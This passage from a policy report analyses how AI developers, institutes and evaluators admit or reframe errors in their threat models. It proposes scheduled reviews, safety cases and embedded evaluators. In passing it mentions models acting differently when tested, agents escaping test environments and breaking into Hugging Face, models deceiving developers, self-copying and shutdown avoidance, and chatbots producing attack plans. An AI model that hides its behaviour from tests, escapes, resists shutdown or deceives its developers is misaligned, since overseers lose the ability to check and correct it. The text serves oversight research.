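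Staff are also more likely to expose a company for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it. An employee who thinks the company is underestimating a deadly danger has a strong reason to resign and write an essay about it, while one who thinks it is overestimating the danger is more likely to complain about the paperwork or move to another team. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that when the people who care most about quality leave first, an organization loses its most useful critics. A company that has lost its most worried researchers may therefore get fewer warnings the next time.

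### The likely first response

Each column in this table describes an error in the body's own threat model. A sceptical critic's threat model usually holds that catastrophe is unlikely and that some other harm, such as disinformation, matters more.

| | Overstated threat | Understated threat | Misplaced threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Relax the safeguard and credit better evidence, because this saves money and pleases customers | Announce repairs before accepting fault, because victims and investors may sue | Redraw the categories in the next policy, because the old ones carried costly promises |
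| Government institutes | Keep the work, perhaps under a broader name, because critics would blame an institute that dropped it before an attack | Add a team or a test, because ministers want to be seen acting | Wait for ministers to change the remit, because officials can then avoid calling the old one wrong |
| Evaluators | Call the old test too crude and build another, because their standing depends on their methods | Point to limited access or time, because developers control both | Add a test for the new danger beside the old one, because their staff are skilled at the old one |
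| Advocacy groups | Say "too early" or credit their own campaign, because donors paid to prevent this danger | Claim vindication, because the error makes the cause more urgent | Present the new danger as part of the old one, because this keeps supporters together |
| Sceptical critics | Move to another harm, because readers value their criticism of the industry more than any one claim | Concede a detail and blame poor management, because this preserves the view that ordinary precautions work | Say the harm came from people or companies, not from AI itself, because this keeps their explanation intact |

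Many of these responses can be honest. An evaluator may really have had too little time, and a campaign may really have averted a danger. The table's predictions are least certain for evaluators, because few have yet had a threat model fail in public.

### Six predictions

Except for the fourth, these predictions cover 2027 and 2028. The percentages are judgments, not the output of a model.

1. Government institutes will add or rename risks faster than they delete them (80 percent confidence). Deletions from the published remits of the British and American institutes would refute this if they equalled or outnumbered additions and renamings combined. The record so far fits only narrowly. Britain renamed its institute in 2025 and added a team on criminal misuse, but it also dropped bias, which suggests that new political priorities can remove a risk that officials would have kept.

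2. Developers will concede errors of method before errors about danger (75 percent). An error of method here means a faulty test, threshold or safeguard. The prediction fails if, in at least half of the corrections they publish, leading developers begin by saying that they misjudged the danger itself. Anthropic's complaint in February 2026 that its thresholds were ambiguous fits, and so does OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's 2024 admission that it had overstated the danger from self-copying models contradicts it.

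3. Developers will usually give their fullest account of a serious failure only after somebody outside has part of the evidence (70 percent). It would count against this if, in at least half of such failures, they disclosed the main facts before any victim, journalist or outside evaluator had evidence of them. The record is mixed. The Hugging Face breach and the German wiki fit, but Anthropic's disclosure of its unfiltered contractor chats does not.

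4. Anthropic will keep its warning about existential risk in its annual reports for 2026 and 2027, even if it lowers its own estimates of the danger (90 percent). One report without the warning would refute this. Nothing has tested it yet, because Anthropic has not published an annual report as a listed company.

5. An evaluator that misses a danger will first blame limited access, limited time or an unreliable test (70 percent). The prediction is wrong if most evaluators in this position begin by saying that they were looking for the wrong danger or had thought it less serious. Apollo Research's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 showed that an evaluator can be open about the limits of its tests. No threat model had failed in that case, though, so it counts neither for nor against.

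6. Advocacy groups and sceptical critics will concede dates, plans and particular mistakes while keeping their overall view of how dangerous AI is (80 percent). If at least a quarter of their published corrections also changed that overall view, the prediction would be wrong. MIRI fits, since it admitted that its research push had largely failed but kept its threat model. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly fit, although their concessions about dangers during development and testing came closer to the centre of their argument than this prediction would lead one to expect.

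### Why the fit so far proves little

Only later events can test these predictions, because anyone writing them in December 2026 already knows what happened in 2025 and 2026. A person who looks for 20 possible patterns in a handful of cases, where each pattern has a 10 percent chance of appearing by luck, has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one even if none of them is real. If the confidence levels are right and the predictions are independent, the chance that all six come true is only about 21 percent, so at least one will probably fail.

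A prediction that comes true will be weak evidence for this account if a rival account predicts the same thing. The obvious rival is that these bodies are following the evidence. Much of the evidence on AI capabilities in 2026 pointed to growing danger, so an honest institute would also have added risks to its list. A danger that starts to look smaller would better test the first prediction, for example if a large repeat of the laboratory trial found that current models give novices no useful help. An institute driven by fear of blame would then keep the same number of people on that danger and find a new reason for doing so, while one that follows the evidence would move some of them to other work and say why.

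The second prediction has a similar weakness. A company often finds out that a test was faulty before it knows what a better test would have shown, so an honest company may also admit to the faulty test first. Cases in which the company already had evidence about the danger when it admitted only to a bad test could separate the two explanations. Outsiders can seldom identify those cases from company announcements, but court documents and former employees may show what the company knew at the time.

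## Tests and review dates set in advance

AI institutions could make similar predictions about their own threat models by stating in advance what evidence would show a model to be wrong and setting a date to check. Errors are hard to admit partly because someone has to raise the subject. An official who reopens a settled rule has to explain why, and critics will assume that something has gone wrong. If the rule comes up for review every two years anyway, the official can change it without admitting a mistake.

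In the earlier model, reframing had a lower expected loss than open revision as long as the chance of exposure was below 40 percent. If a scheduled review cuts the loss from revising from 10 units to 5, reframing has the lower expected loss only when that chance is below 15 percent. But if the review doesn't require an institution to admit a mistake, the institution can change its position without saying what was wrong with the old one. The review counts as revision only if the institution quotes the old claim and judges it.

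### How rarely agencies plan to change their minds

Every American president from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton told federal agencies to review their existing rules. Only George H. W. Bush's 1992 effort produced a public account of what the agencies did, and a senior Republican adviser on regulation found it hard to identify any specific change that resulted.

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use "planned adaptation" for a programme that commits in advance to re-evaluating a policy and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation. Of the 32 review initiatives they collected, mostly in health, safety and the environment, five qualified. These covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

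McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the 32 because they could not confirm that agencies had carried them out or had changed anything substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies gathered evidence or changed rules, but did not do both. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule. The search was informal, so five in 32 is not a reliable rate, but it suggests that a promise to review does little by itself.

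Agencies had some good reasons for their reluctance. It is harder to make a company obey a rule that may soon be relaxed, changing course can look like weakness, and officials said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. Companies and campaigners didn't push for reviews either. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear losing if a rule is reopened. In the clearest cases of planned adaptation, Congress or another outside body imposed it on the agency.

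Scheduled reviews also encourage research, because everyone knows that the question will reopen in a few years and that a study finished by then could change the answer. When an agency presents a decision as final, nobody has much reason to pay for studies of whether it was right.

### Air quality, every five years or so

The most developed of the five programmes reviews the limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets for six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress required the agency to review the science behind each limit every five years, starting in 1980. EPA scientists summarize the evidence, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. Different people therefore judge the evidence and run the pollution programme.

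The EPA missed the five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. Even so, by 2009 it had reviewed the limits for all six pollutants, tightening some and relaxing others. The EPA had first worried about visible black smoke, but research showed that smaller particles did more harm, so it moved the limit to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added one for those under 2.5. Congress had funded much of that research with the coming reviews in mind. In this report's terms, the EPA had partly misplaced the threat, and it corrected the error without a scandal.

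The schedule did not keep politics out of the decisions. In 2018 the EPA's leaders disbanded a panel of specialists in particle pollution that was due to advise on the next review. Its former members met anyway and recommended a tighter limit, but the agency kept the old one in 2020. Under a new president, the agency lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024. Under the next president, it asked a court in November 2025 to strike down the lower limit. The reviews still left published evidence, so outsiders could see when officials departed from their scientists' advice.

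### Who can change a compute threshold

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Legislators chose this measure because a developer can calculate it before a model exists, but a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could then be matched in three years with about 4 × 10²⁴. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more and more unremarkable models pass the threshold. A reviewer could reasonably want to lower the threshold to cover capable models trained with less computing, or raise it to exclude the unremarkable ones.

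The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, if developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. It must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Act sets no timetable for revising the threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel.

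California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider scientific and technical developments, thresholds used elsewhere, the views of academics and companies, and whether developers could tell in advance if the law would apply to them. The legislature has to pass any change. New York's RAISE Act also puts a threshold of 10²⁶ in the statute, so changing it ordinarily requires legislation. The act also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports.

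In early December 2026, neither state's system had been through a full cycle. California's first recommendations were due within weeks, on the same day New York's law was to take effect. Of the three, only California requires regular review of the number, while the EU can act on its findings without passing a new law. A better design would combine these features in an annual recommendation that takes effect unless legislators object.

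The US government took a third approach. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the June 2026 executive order required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Outsiders can't tell whether officials move a classified threshold because of the evidence or because a company complained.

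### Saying what would change your mind

A review date is of limited use if nobody has said what the reviewers should look for. The simplest advance test is a forecast with a date and a probability, like those the AI Futures Project publishes. The forecast also needs a rule for judging it. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that an AI-driven attack would be severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. In discussing what would count as fulfilling the prediction, the report notes that the UN Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI, so a routine meeting would prove little.

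People can also say in advance how much a result would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to get two opposed groups to do this in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests, and 11 specialists worried about AI. It recruited the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, its funder, and through the effective altruism community, so that group was not a random sample of experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, compared with 31 hours for the typical member of the worried group.

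The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worriers' fell from 25 to 20 percent, though many participants did not attribute their change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they differed on what would follow and when. The worriers' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

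The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, so a positive finding would worry them, while a negative one would reassure the worried participants. But one of the top questions was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

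Stating conditions like these can also expose inconsistent estimates. Suppose someone worried about AI puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If finding them would raise her estimate to 25 percent, not finding them must lower it to 12.5 percent, because the average of the two, weighted by their chances, must equal her current estimate (0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 20). If she says that not finding them would leave her at 20 percent, the weighted average is 23 percent, which should already be her estimate. An institution makes the same mistake if it would raise its estimate after a bad result but not lower it after a good one, and it can discover this before it runs the test.

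Small changes of belief are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars in various fields who had taken part in such collaborations, reports that about 34 percent described a change of belief, 24 percent described none and the rest said it was complicated. The benefit for AI institutions is the record that such a collaboration leaves. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents were arguably close to the demonstrations that the sceptics said would change their minds, and asking the same people again would be an easy way to find out whether the break-ins had done so.

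The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier and larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 questions to be resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts.

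Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, although that result seems to favor the people who worry more about AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. An institute therefore can't choose between threat models by adopting the views of whoever was right about last year's benchmarks. It needs forecasts about the steps in the threat model, such as whether novices with AI will complete a laboratory task.

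### Nine predictions about a terrorist attack

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what caused it. Casper and colleagues end theirs with nine predictions, which they call falsifiable, about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI may occur.

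In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Stephen Casper says the event must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from some of the new AI laws. Two people counting casualties should usually agree on whether an attack is large enough to qualify.

People might disagree about whether AI enabled an attack. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of Boko Haram told her the group began using AI years ago, and describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. Juelich also co-wrote the pre-mortem. If a group like that used a chatbot to translate messages and then killed 60 people with a chemical weapon, a company could say that AI had made no difference, while a campaigner could say that this was the event everyone had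 feared. A stricter test would require investigators to name a step that the attackers had failed at, or could not have managed, without AI.

One prediction Casper described to Pazzanese is also hard to refute. He thinks the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a poorly safeguarded model that a company keeps on its own servers. The only other possibility is a well-safeguarded model on a company's servers, and after an attack hardly anyone will call the safeguards good. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. If that makes all four poorly safeguarded, the prediction excludes very little. Specifying now which safeguards would count as good would fix this.

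The pre-mortem's predictions are about how an attack would happen, so a decade without one would not count against them. They are still useful because, after an attack, every company and agency involved will have a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen it, and a list of likely mistakes published beforehand makes that claim much harder to defend. Judging whether the threat is overstated would also require a forecast, such as the probability of such an attack by the end of 2028.

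### Safety cases that can lapse

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, divided into smaller claims that each need evidence. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices do serious harm if its safeguards failed. The developer pays a "red team" to get past the safeguards, measures how long this takes, and estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that long.

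The conclusion holds only while its supporting claims are true, so a developer could, for each claim, name an observation that would void the case. The conditions on the right are examples.

| Claim in the safety case | What would void it |
|---|---|
| The test questions resemble those a real attacker would ask | Investigators find a serious attempt that relied on other kinds of question |
| The red team is more capable than novice attackers | An amateur gets past the safeguards faster than the red team did |
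| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Evaluators show that it recognizes the tests and acts differently |
| The safeguards stay in place | Records show that the filters were off |

Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats would have met the last condition, but the filters recorded nothing while they were off. Somebody therefore needs to watch for a voiding condition, preferably using a separate system. Meeting the condition also needs to have a consequence, such as restricting the model until the developer has a new argument. Otherwise the developer can note that the case has lapsed and carry on.

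Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to act before the risk reaches the limit. They assume, as a placeholder, that noticing and fixing a problem takes a month, so the developer has to forecast the risk a month ahead, including how high it could go if safeguards suddenly stopped working. If the limit is 100 units and the risk could grow by at most 25 percent in that month, the developer must respond when the estimate reaches 80. If-then commitments usually lack this margin, which is one reason people argue so heatedly about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

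### When revising is too easy

The main objection is that making rules easier to revise also makes them easier to weaken. Some of Anthropic's changes to its policy reduced its obligations just as they were becoming hard to meet. Scheduled reviews also give lobbyists a date to prepare for, and they can give officials an excuse to ignore new evidence until the next review.

Making every change difficult would preserve mistaken precautions and slow down necessary ones. The usual answer is to let an institution tighten a safeguard by itself but require outside approval to relax one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer proposes ten relaxations and six are justified. If it decides alone, all ten go through and four are mistakes. If an outside reviewer approves 90 percent of the justified proposals and 30 percent of the others, an average of 6.6 go through, and 1.2 of those, or about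 18 percent, are mistakes. The reviewer also rejects an average of 0.6 justified proposals.

A reviewer who fears blame may even refuse nearly every request to lift a precaution, for the same reasons that kept British residents' blood out of American blood banks until 2022. A developer that expects this may hesitate to adopt a precaution at all. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether its model needed them, and it might not have done so if turning them off had required somebody else's permission. The rule therefore has to require the reviewer to answer by a deadline and to explain a refusal as fully as an approval.

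### A sample clause

The following clause applies these ideas to the filters that stop novices from getting help with biological weapons. The numbers are illustrative.

1. *Claim.* The developer keeps these filters because it believes that, without them, its best model could at least double a novice's chance of success at key laboratory tasks.
2. *Review.* Every six months, and within 30 days of any trigger below, the developer publishes a decision to keep, tighten or relax the filters. The decision quotes the previous claim and says whether it was right, wrong from the start, or right until something changed.
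3. *Tightening.* The developer strengthens the filters within 14 days if a laboratory trial shows that AI help at least doubles novices' success even at the low end of the plausible range, or if anyone demonstrates a universal jailbreak. It needs nobody's permission.
4. *Relaxing.* The developer may propose weaker filters if a trial rules out a doubling even at the high end of the range, and if a short follow-up test finds that its newest model gives no more help than the one in the trial.
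5. *Approval.* An outside reviewer, whom the developer cannot dismiss over the decision, answers within 60 days and publishes the reasons. The old filters stay on until the reviewer approves the change, and return if a tightening trigger occurs later.
6. *Evidence.* The developer pays for one independent trial a year, and the researchers publish its design before it starts.

The 2025 laboratory trial illustrates this clause. Its plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes a doubling, so neither trigger fires. The developer keeps the filters and has to say that the trial could not settle the question. Neither the developer nor its critics can present the result as proof that the filters are necessary or useless.

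If the true effect is the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated, a trial would need roughly three times as many people, about 480, to rule out a doubling. At the original cost per person, that comes to about $6 million. A leading developer can easily afford that, but small developers would have to share a trial. The follow-up test in part 4 is the weakest point, because newer models will usually give more help than older ones, and then the developer can't propose anything. In practice, the clause would more often let a developer relax its filters for an older model, or for a task that turned out not to matter, than for its newest product.

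The clause also depends on a threshold that a trial can't determine. Somebody has to decide that doubling a novice's chances is enough to justify the trouble filters cause legitimate biologists. A developer that wanted weaker filters could argue for tripling instead, and might be right, but under this clause it would have to make that argument before it knew the trial's result.

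## Separating the discovery of an error from its punishment

A developer that followed such a clause would sometimes have to publicly admit that it had been wrong, and its lawyers would worry about who could use the admission against it. American aviation has reduced this fear since the 1970s by having one organization look for errors and another punish them.

### Investigators who can't punish anyone

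The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and publishes its view of the probable cause, but it can't fine an airline or write a safety rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, can do both. Congress made the NTSB independent of that department in 1975, partly because an investigation may find that the regulator was at fault. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the secretary of transportation must respond formally to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any.

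The U.S. Code also bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages over the accident. Courts generally admit the factual findings of individual investigators, such as measurements of the wreckage, so victims keep most of their evidence but have to prove fault from those facts themselves. A similar rule for AI would let people harmed by a model use its logs in court, but not an outside investigator's conclusion about why the developer's threat model had failed.

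### Reports that go to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA responded with a national reporting programme, according to *NASA ASRS reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA.

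Pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. According to an FAA circular, NASA receives the reports, removes identifying details and publishes what it learns.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid the penalty, even if the FAA finds out some other way. According to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a note by the law firm Shackelford, adds that the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule even when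 it waives the penalty.

NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight training site Boldmethod. That is good evidence that pilots trust the system but weak evidence that it prevents crashes. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but airlines also got better engines, better training and ground-proximity alarms, which the FAA required soon after the Virginia crash. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, as it was on the hospital wards, especially since pilots have an extra reason to report when they expect a penalty.

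### Repairs as evidence of fault

American law also protects people who make repairs after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone who sues over the injury can't use the repair to prove that the defendant was negligent or that a product was defective. If a hotel adds a handrail after a guest falls, the guest's lawyer can't tell the jury that the handrail proves the stairs were unsafe.

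The rule's drafters thought a repair was weak evidence of fault, since a careful owner might also make one after a pure accident. An English judge had made the point in 1869, rejecting the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The drafters also feared that owners would leave stairs unsafe if fixing them counted as an admission of fault.

Rule 407 would only partly protect an AI developer that tightened its filters after an attack. A lawyer can still mention the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the developer denies it. Many courts also refuse to extend the rule to the internal inquiry that led to the repair, so a jury might read the memo explaining what was wrong with the old threat model without ever hearing about the new filter. A company that wants to limit its liability therefore does best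 to change the safeguard without explaining why.

Large companies may not need the protection. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of the rule did not apply when people sued a manufacturer over a defective product without having to prove negligence. It reasoned that a mass producer would fix a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it alone would bring many more lawsuits. Much the same reasoning applies to an AI company that has understated a threat.

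### Apologies with and without compensation

By 2019, 39 American states and the District of Columbia had laws that stopped patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence of malpractice. Most of these laws protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

Early evidence on apology laws was encouraging. The economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu estimated in 2011 that the laws raised the number of claims closed by about 15 percent, which they took as a sign of faster settlement, and reduced payments in the most severe cases. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), by Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, used more detailed data from an insurer that covered 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty. Over eight years, the laws made no substantial difference to surgeons' chance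 of facing a claim or to the average payment. For doctors in the specialty who did not regularly operate, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

This is probably because an apology can reveal a mistake that patients didn't know about. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 estimated that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 injured patients would sue. Apologizing to everyone halves that number to 10, but also reveals the mistake to the other 980. If 3 percent of them then sue, the hospital faces about 39 lawsuits instead of 20. Surgeons may have escaped this effect because their patients can more often see for themselves that something went wrong.

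The University of Michigan's hospitals went further and, from 2001, investigated injuries, told patients what they had found, and offered compensation when the care had been at fault. When they thought the care had been reasonable, they said so and defended it in court. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the periods before and after the full programme began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the monthly rate of total liability costs fell by about 59 percent.

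The programme can't be credited with the whole drop, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The university also employed its doctors and insured itself, so one organization could decide to pay. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes found that new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of them and liability worsened at none. This result is more modest, but it is evidence against the fear that admitting errors would be financially ruinous.

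Michigan had no apology law until 2011, and that law still lets patients use an admission of fault as evidence, so the university got its results without legal protection for its admissions. When an apology is protected, the injured person learns about the error but still has to sue to get their medical bills paid. The survey experiments on accepting blame may have been so encouraging because the participants had not been injured by the executive they were judging and so needed no compensation.

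Hugging Face demanded information and computing power from OpenAI after the July breach, which was much closer to Michigan's approach than to an apology law. Michigan's approach works less well when a threat was overstated. A biologist who spent a year working around needless filters has usually lost time and has no claim to settle. The nearest thing to compensation is to relax the filter quickly and explain why.

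### Evaluators inside AI companies

No AI equivalent of the NTSB exists, but in late 2026 two companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff have equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

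Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had similarly promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators with narrower rights. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did |
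| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
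| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees may soften its reports. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from their employees, though it accepts large amounts of free computing from them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also rules out payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment and approves the staff who take part. Goodfire is a commercial company. The Information reported that Goodfire had turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, or at least OpenAI's interest in making one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

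The programme is a small example of reframing. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements and that the field has no standards for them yet.

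### Would they expose a reframing?

An evaluator's right to publish can matter as much as its access to evidence. In the earlier cost model, reframing was the company's better option as long as the chance of exposure was below 40 percent. Suppose journalists and former staff alone create a 20 percent chance of exposure. An evaluator has a 50 percent chance of seeing the relevant evidence, an 80 percent chance of recognizing what it means, and a 50 percent chance of getting it past the company's redactions. That adds an independent 20 percent chance (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5), bringing the total to 36 percent, so the company still reframes. If the evidence had a 90 percent chance of surviving redaction, the total would be about 49 percent and the company would do better to revise.

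METR's arrangement with Anthropic does the most to raise the chance that an error is exposed. METR was able to say publicly that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic changed its position within days. METR's finding drew on eleven weeks at the company and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

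But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Redactions hardly affected the conclusions of METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. In November, however, METR had to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. In September, Cotra (2026) had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on evaluators' opaque judgment, arguing that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone simply to verify a company's claims.

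The British Parliament soon ran into the same problem when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. On December 4, White refused on the company's behalf, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that offers to read it in confidence.

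The arrangements at OpenAI do less to raise the chance of exposure. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule about employees' statements is a bigger obstacle. To show that a company has reframed a claim, an evaluator needs to know what the company's staff used to think it meant, and the staff are usually the best source. If an engineer tells Apollo that everyone knew an old threshold was wrong, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other proof. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know where to ask.

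Transluce will compare OpenAI's internal alignment tests with how its models behave, so it could reveal that OpenAI had described a test too generously. But the most capable model in the Hugging Face breach was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Under Transluce's terms, findings about such a model would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board rather than to the public. METR may find misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, though at first only in one training run. Goodfire is the least likely to expose anything, but its research may help OpenAI discover errors it doesn't know about.

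All five arrangements focus on how models behave now, and none explicitly assigns an evaluator to compare a company's new claims with its old ones. Adding this would take little work. Whenever a company changed a threshold or dropped a category, an evaluator could read the internal discussion and publish one sentence on whether the company's stated reason was the main one.

### Near misses, and who would keep the records

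Evaluators see one company for a few months, while a reporting system could collect mistakes from every company for years. An AI near miss might be an agent that got out of its test environment but found nothing to attack, or a filter that somebody switched back on before anyone exploited the gap. An article on Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes a case from government work in which British prosecutors submitted two legal authorities that did not exist, possibly because someone had used AI. The error was found before the main hearing, and the prosecution service apologized and checked 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. The article points out that this check shows whether one lawyer repeated the mistake, but not whether colleagues working the same way could make it too.

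When a threat model proves wrong, the most useful entry in such a report would be the assumption that failed. Other developers can learn little from reading only that an agent escaped, however alarming that is. If they also read that the developer had wrongly assumed agents could not communicate between tests, they would know to check whether their own agents can.

Existing law covers little of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Most categories of incident require death or injury, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September asking what reporting rules applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach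 and whether they were adequate (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

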